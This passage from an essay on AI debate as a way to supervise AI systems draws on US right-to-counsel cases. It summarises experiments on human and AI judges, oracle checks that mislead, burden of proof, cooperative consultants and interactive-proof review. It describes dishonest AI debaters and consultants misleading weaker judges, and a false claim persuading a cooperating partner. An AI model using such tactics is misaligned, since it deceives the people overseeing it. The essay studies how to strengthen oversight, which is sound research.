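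They warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and describe their two conditions as a hypothesis that fits the results. In every pair, either both conditions held or both failed. No pair combined a superior critic with a judge who ignored it, or a careful judge with a critic who had nothing to add, so the experiment cannot show how much each condition matters by itself. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. For the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points. All the tasks had answers that a computer could verify, and these are not the tasks for which developers most need debate.

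### People and AI models as judges of the same debaters

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues kept the advocates the same and changed the judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the country funded research into them and gave up because they were not viable. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of up to 100 words.

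The team recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept 507 responses after excluding, for example, people who failed an attention check. In the main experiment, 92 people each read a single debate. Before and after reading it, they chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. Another 80 people did the same but questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate.

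Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 did. The judges did not change their minds at random, which alone could have raised the accuracy of a group that started below half. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the true statement, while only four of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the false one. Most of the improvement came from judges who began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

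In consultancy, 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, but their average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for people who read a debate. So a lone advocate made people more confident without making them more accurate. The results are weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy, because the two groups' final accuracy differed by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

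AI judges given no instructions about what to believe had mixed results:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

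Gemma, a small AI model, did no better than a coin toss after reading debates between the same advocates who had helped people. GPT-5.2 did improve, though, so the study's title is a little too strong when it states that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate.

One likely reason for the difference is that the AI judges already knew most of the facts, since they started at 92% accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information. To create more room for improvement, they instructed AI judges to begin with either a true or a false belief about the topic, which lowered accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and that of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with the false belief, debate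 lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge model to adopt a point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

Combining judges' votes helped people more than models. After the experiment, the team put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. Votes among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain, and a vote cannot correct mistakes that the copies share.

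### Weak models in place of human judges

Many debate experiments use a weak AI model as the judge because it is cheap to run and can read thousands of debates. The model is supposed to stand in for a person who supervises a much more capable system. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models and 507 from people.

The difference between Gemma and the human judges suggests that replacing human judges with AI ones can make debate look worse than it is. If researchers had tested these debates only on small models, they would have concluded that debate makes judges worse. An AI judge can also make debate look too effective, since GPT-5.2 ended at 90% largely because of what it knew beforehand. Researchers should therefore measure the change from each judge's own starting point and report both the starting and final figures.

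A model that scores low on a knowledge test can still judge differently from a layperson. The people in this study knew little about the topics but could often tell which argument was better. The gpt-oss judge in the programming experiment assessed solutions fairly well on its own, but largely stopped checking them when a critic took part. How a model judges also depends on the wording of its instructions. Simpler wording improved one judge's verdicts after consultancy, but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores after both consultancy and debate.

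Earlier findings from AI judges, whether positive or mixed, are therefore weak evidence about people. This includes the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues (2024) on tasks where nothing was hidden. Researchers could check a sample of the same debates with human judges, as Khan and colleagues did for debates about hidden stories. The human evidence is also limited, because the 92 people in the main experiment each chose between two short statements, and nobody has shown that they would do as well with a long program or a scientific proof.

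Experiments with AI judges are still relevant. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI model's verdicts supplied the reward, so the AI was the real judge and not a substitute for one. Developers who plan to train models this way need to know how that judge behaves.

### Telling a bad advocate from a bad judge

Adding an advocate may fail to improve the verdicts because the advocate had nothing useful to say, the judge ignored it, or the judge was already right. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which. *Strickland* has a similar weakness. If a judge would have ignored good evidence, a lawyer's failure to present it did not change the result, so the defendant's claim fails even if the lawyer did nothing.

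Experimenters with an answer key can score the critic separately from the judge. The critic fails as an advocate if it endorses a wrong solution. This was the critics' most common error, occurring on 7% to 20% of problems, depending on the pair. Critics also objected to some correct solutions. On one puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and repeated the mistake even after the proposer quoted the row again. On a programming problem, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step, and reported a failure that did not exist.

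Developers can address such failures by improving the advocate. A critic that could run the program would not have needed to trace it by hand. The lawyers in *Powell* needed time to investigate, and Washington's lawyer could have made more telephone calls. Where the critic is no better than the judge, as in the two pairs that did not benefit, the obvious first step is to try a more capable critic.

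If the critic is right and the judge still decides wrongly, a better advocate may not help. The critic who raised the input of zero had already found the decisive case, but the judge answered it by citing a line of code that did not exist. Something similar happened at Gideon's retrial, where the State of Florida already had a lawyer. The prosecutor tried to explain that Henry Cook's theft case had gone to a juvenile court, but Judge McCrary upheld an objection.

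Assigned counsel can give a judge evidence and arguments the judge would otherwise not have. Black's four premises concern only whether that material reaches the judge or jury. He assumed they could then weigh it, but developers who choose an AI model as the judge have to test whether the model can.

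## Safeguards other than a second advocate

In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that better procedure can sometimes replace a lawyer, even for someone who may go to jail. AI developers have comparable options, such as letting the judge ask questions or check facts, and researchers have tested several.

### Four substitutes for a lawyer

A South Carolina court had ordered Michael Turner (not the Turner who defended Gideon) to pay $51.73 a week to support his child. By January 2008 he owed $5,728.76, and a judge had to decide whether he was in contempt of court. Under state law, a parent who cannot pay is not in contempt, so the case depended on whether Turner could pay. Neither he nor the child's mother, Rebecca Rogers, had a lawyer.

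When the judge asked if he had anything to say, Turner apologised, described his drug use, and said he had broken his back and applied for disability benefits. The judge asked him nothing further and sentenced him to 12 months. The printed order had a line on whether Turner had been able to pay, and the judge left it unmarked.

All nine justices rejected an automatic right to a lawyer at such hearings. The five-justice majority reasoned that a parent's ability to pay is often a simple question, that the other parent may have no lawyer either, and that four other safeguards can greatly reduce the risk of jailing someone wrongly. The majority ruled for Turner because he had received neither a lawyer nor these safeguards. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that neither side had raised the safeguards, which the federal government had suggested as an outside party.

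Rogers, the other parent, had no lawyer either, so Black's third premise, that the opponent has a skilled advocate, was false in this case. If the state had given a lawyer only to Turner, Rogers would have had to face a lawyer without one, as Gideon did. The majority warned that this "asymmetry of representation" could make the hearings less fair overall and cost families money they were owed. AI developers can avoid the problem by running a second copy of the same model to argue the other side.

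The Court did not decide what should happen when a parent owes the money to the state, which would probably have a lawyer. *Turner* is therefore no authority for relying on the four safeguards against a skilled advocate, and a judge in consultancy faces exactly that. Each safeguard does have a rough counterpart in AI debate:

| Safeguard in *Turner* | Possible counterpart in AI debate |
|---|---|
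| Notice that ability to pay is the critical issue | The judge tells the debaters which fact will decide the question |
| A form asking for financial information | A fixed list of questions that every debater must answer |
| A chance to respond at the hearing | A rebuttal, or an answer to the judge's questions |
| An express finding that the parent can pay | A written reason for the verdict that someone else can check |

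The form may be the most useful of these. For bridges, it could require the latest inspection and the current weight limit for each span, so the clerk would not have to know what to ask. An engineer would have to write it, but only once for all bridges. A standard form works for questions that come up repeatedly, but much less well for new ones.

A written finding can help someone catch a mistake, though it does not prevent one. The gpt-oss judge that wrongly rejected a critic's objection gave a reason that anyone could have seen was false by looking at the program. In two experiments with AI judges, the chance to respond with a rebuttal made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

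### Rules about what debaters may say

American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default, but a judge may exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Rules like this are based on the assumption that jurors make predictable mistakes.

Developers could borrow such rules by training debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. Courts have long experience with high-stakes arguments, so their rules may identify the arguments most likely to mislead. But courts also have aims other than accuracy, such as keeping conversations between lawyers and clients confidential, even though this can hide the truth. The people who wrote the rules may also have been wrong about what misleads jurors. And a mediator may need expertise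 that the judge lacks to recognise a misleading argument.

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) defends excluding some evidence for a different reason, its effect on incentives. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people at a concert got in without paying, and nobody can produce a ticket stub. A person picked at random is 60% likely to be a gate-crasher. In the paper's model of civil cases, a court should ignore such statistics, along with the defendant's reputation, and start from even odds. This produces more wrong verdicts than using all the information would, but it gives people the strongest incentive to take care beforehand, because the verdict then depends on evidence of what they did.

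A similar trade-off arises when verdicts serve as the reward for training a model. If the judge ignores the model's record, the model has more reason to present good evidence, but the verdicts are somewhat less accurate.

Rules are easiest to enforce when software can apply them without knowing which debater is right. Khan and colleagues used software that marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the story, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. They suggest that debates about physics could rely on experimental data in the same way, and that debates about mathematics may need simulators. Knowledge a model absorbed in training is harder to check, because the model may have no source to cite.

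A quotation can pass this test and still mislead, as Alice's half-sentence from the repair certificate did. Software that always displayed the full sentence would have revealed what she left out, without Bob's help. It would not have revealed the flood inspection, though, because Alice had no reason to quote it.

### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues also tested whether human judges decide better when they take part in a debate. Some judges could comment or question the debaters after each round, while others read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate, which surprised the team because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

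Perhaps the judges' questions added little because each debater already had a reason to raise the points its opponent wanted to avoid. The rules Michael and colleagues gave their AI debaters relied on this. A debater could ignore an objection, but its opponent could keep raising it. If so, questions should matter more with only one advocate. But the human judges in consultancy could ask anything and still often failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

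The result from Khan and colleagues comes from questions about stories hidden from the judge, where the debaters could quote the answer. A judge's questions might help more when the hard part is understanding an argument, but so far there is little evidence that they can replace an opponent.

### When a few checks make things worse

A judge could instead check some of the debaters' claims. In April 2026, a researcher tested this with debates on 106 questions about three fictional continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a page describing each continent, including its politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had read the descriptions, debated over three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge had not read the descriptions but could ask a third copy, the oracle, whether the text supported a particular statement. The oracle was supposed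 to answer yes, no or "not addressed".

The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won:

| Queries allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With two queries, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about six in 318 debates to about 30. The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one and found two main causes.

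About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when it asked the oracle to check a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected the statement. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid, and did not mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

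The smaller judge made about 80% of its new mistakes in a different way, by checking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's conclusion. The town clerk could easily do the same. If the clerk used their only query to confirm that the bridge carried 44 tonnes in 2019, Alice would seem more trustworthy, even though nobody disputes that test and the flood came after it.

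A better oracle might remove the first kind of mistake. The second is harder to fix because the checks were accurate. Software that verifies every quotation applies the same check to both sides, but a judge limited to two queries may check only one side, or only points that don't matter.

The experiment was small and used fairly weak models. The larger judge had almost no room to improve, since it was right 98% of the time without checking anything. The perfect score with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates, and a judge who was wrong 7% of the time would get 39 in a row right about once in 17 attempts, so it is unclear whether 20 queries are better than none. There is stronger evidence that one or two queries hurt the larger judge, at least for this oracle.

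### Who loses when the evidence runs out

A judge also needs a rule for debates in which neither side proves its case. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a burden-of-proof rule divides the task of presenting evidence between the parties. The party with the burden loses if neither side presents the decisive evidence.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. He showed that hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from assigning the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn something even from an inconclusive contest.

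A simplified example, not Shin's own model, shows how this can work. Suppose a single document settles whether the lorry can cross, and it is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob. Alice finds it 90% of the time and Bob 50% of the time. Each shows the document only if it helps their own case, and the clerk can verify it.

If the document favours Alice, it stays hidden 10% of the time. If it favours Bob, it stays hidden 50% of the time. When nobody shows it, it is therefore five times as likely to favour Bob. The clerk's error rate depends on what he or she does in that situation:

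| Procedure | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Rule against Alice if no document appears | 5% |
| Rule against Bob if no document appears | 25% |
| Search without the debaters, find the document 70% of the time, and otherwise guess | 15% |

The clerk does best by putting the burden of proof on Alice, the better-informed debater, because her silence is stronger evidence. A gap between the debaters can therefore be useful if the judge knows which of them is better informed. If both found the document 70% of the time, the average of their actual chances, the clerk would be wrong 15% of the time whoever had the burden. Developers who use two copies of one model therefore gain nothing from this rule.

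Demougin and Fluet reach a similar conclusion about lawsuits. When the evidence so far could support either side, the burden of proof should tend to fall on the better-informed party, which in a negligence case may be the physician rather than the patient. They also point out that a presumption can sustain itself. If courts treat a physician's silence as a sign of negligence, careful physicians produce their records, so silence really does suggest negligence. Without that presumption, even a careful physician may not bother to produce records, so silence is only weak evidence of negligence.

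Their remedy is either a fixed rule or a more active judge, who announces during the case how he will rule if no more evidence appears. The town clerk could say that the answer will be no unless someone produces a current certificate for every span. This would put pressure on Alice even if Bob were absent.

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. At Gideon's first trial, the prosecution already had the burden and met it with a witness whom Gideon could not cross-examine effectively. Similarly, a better-informed debater can meet the burden by showing misleading evidence.

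### Giving no verdict

A judge who is unsure may be able to decline to answer. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose from 88% to 94%. This implies that judges were right on about 77% of the excluded questions. Debate beat consultancy at every confidence threshold.

Encouraging judges to abstain does not necessarily help. In an experiment reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges abstained more often when they had a stronger incentive to do so, but they were most accurate when they saw no arguments and had no strong incentive to abstain.

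A criminal court cannot leave a defendant's case undecided indefinitely, but developers can drop a doubtful question from training or send it to an expert. But if the lorry is waiting at the bridge, giving no answer has the same effect as saying no. And if judges abstain mostly on the hardest questions, the remaining verdicts may look reliable while the questions developers most wanted help with go unanswered.

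### Asking the advocates to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* replaces argument with cooperation. Two AI consultants start with different answers and try to find the correct one together. In each round, they look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or a step in a calculation, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

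The experiment covered 620 difficult academic questions on which exactly one of two consultants was initially right. It used two pairs of consultants, three sets of questions and two weak judges. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time when the consultants cooperated, 57.0% when they saw each consultant's independent arguments, and 49.2% after debate. Most of the improvement over debate therefore did not depend on cooperation.

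The judges contributed little. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of questions, and one judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Judging from the accuracy figures, the consultants agreed on a wrong answer roughly a third of the time. The researchers call this an agreement trap. The initial answer of the stronger consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the final answer from the whole procedure.

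Cooperation did help when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time. Judges then averaged about 59% accuracy after cooperation, compared with about 42% after debate. Guessing at random would have scored 50%, so debate did unusually badly here, perhaps because nobody had trained the debaters or selected their best arguments. But debate did slightly better than cooperation when the judge was stronger.

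The researchers also prove that cooperation is at least as good as debate when the judge is weak enough. The proof assumes that one consultant starts with the correct answer, that both are trying to find it, and that the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on. It also assumes that the consultants are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their results. The researchers measure calibration by *β*, the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence in the correct answer and its choice, scored as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

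A consultant that chooses the answer it thinks more likely is wrong with a probability of at most 4*β*. Both consultants are therefore right with a probability of at least

1 − 8*β*.

The weakest judge of a debate is right about half the time, so this guarantee is better than debate only if *β* is below 1/16, or 0.0625. The scores in the experiment ranged from 0.068 to 0.549 and could not have fallen below 0.0625, because the researchers recorded confidence only as 25%, 50% or 75%. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results, and we cannot tell from these measurements whether its condition holds.

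Honesty is the most important assumption. The researchers say that cooperation and debate are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it. An honest opponent in a debate keeps objecting to a lie, whereas a liar in the cooperative procedure who persuades the other consultant has almost certainly persuaded the judge too. Similarly, if a prosecutor talked a defence lawyer into conceding, the client would have no one contesting the prosecution's case, which is one of the extreme situations in which *Cronic* lets a court presume that the trial was unfair.

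### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a single AI system and does not assume that it is honest. A person reviews a fixed claim by asking the system for details and checking them. Only passed checks count as evidence, however persuasive the system's explanations are, and a single failed check leads to rejection. If the person runs out of time before enough checks have passed, the claim also fails, so the burden of proof is on the AI system.

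To know how many checks are enough, the reviewer needs two figures. The first, *q*, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is the least chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the acceptable risk of believing a false claim. If that risk is 5%, the evidence must reach 20. With *q* at one half and no human errors, each pass doubles the evidence, so five passes are enough. The theorem guarantees that the risk stays within *δ* whatever strategy the AI system uses.

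Such a check exists for multiplying two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The reviewer multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. In a worked example, the target is a risk of at most 5% of accepting a wrong answer. Doing the full multiplication by hand leaves a risk of up to 6.2%, because people make mistakes in long calculations. Five of the smaller checks reduce the risk to 3.3% with the same total effort. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is, and if the multiplication were somewhat easier, the full calculation would also meet the target.

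More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If each round has a 98% chance that the AI system answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving is about 90% over five rounds but only about 67% over 20.

The method is much less useful when a claim can be false because of one small detail. Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a list of 20 requirements to check. If only one fails, a random check misses it 95% of the time. The organiser would need 59 independent random checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%, and could check all 20 requirements with less work. The organiser may also follow up suspicious answers, but has to keep making random checks at a rate fixed in advance, because the system might steer the questions away from the conflict.

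Users of the theorem have to find their own checks with known values of *q* and *c*, and many claims have no such checks. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people. In simulations with an AI model as the reviewer, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. But the reviewer rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend.

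In the bridge example, Alice might claim that nothing in the 900 pages reduces the limit after the load test. If one page does, the clerk would need about 2,700 random checks to cut the risk of missing it to 5%, or could read all 900 pages. Bob can point to the right page, and the clerk can read it without having to trust him.
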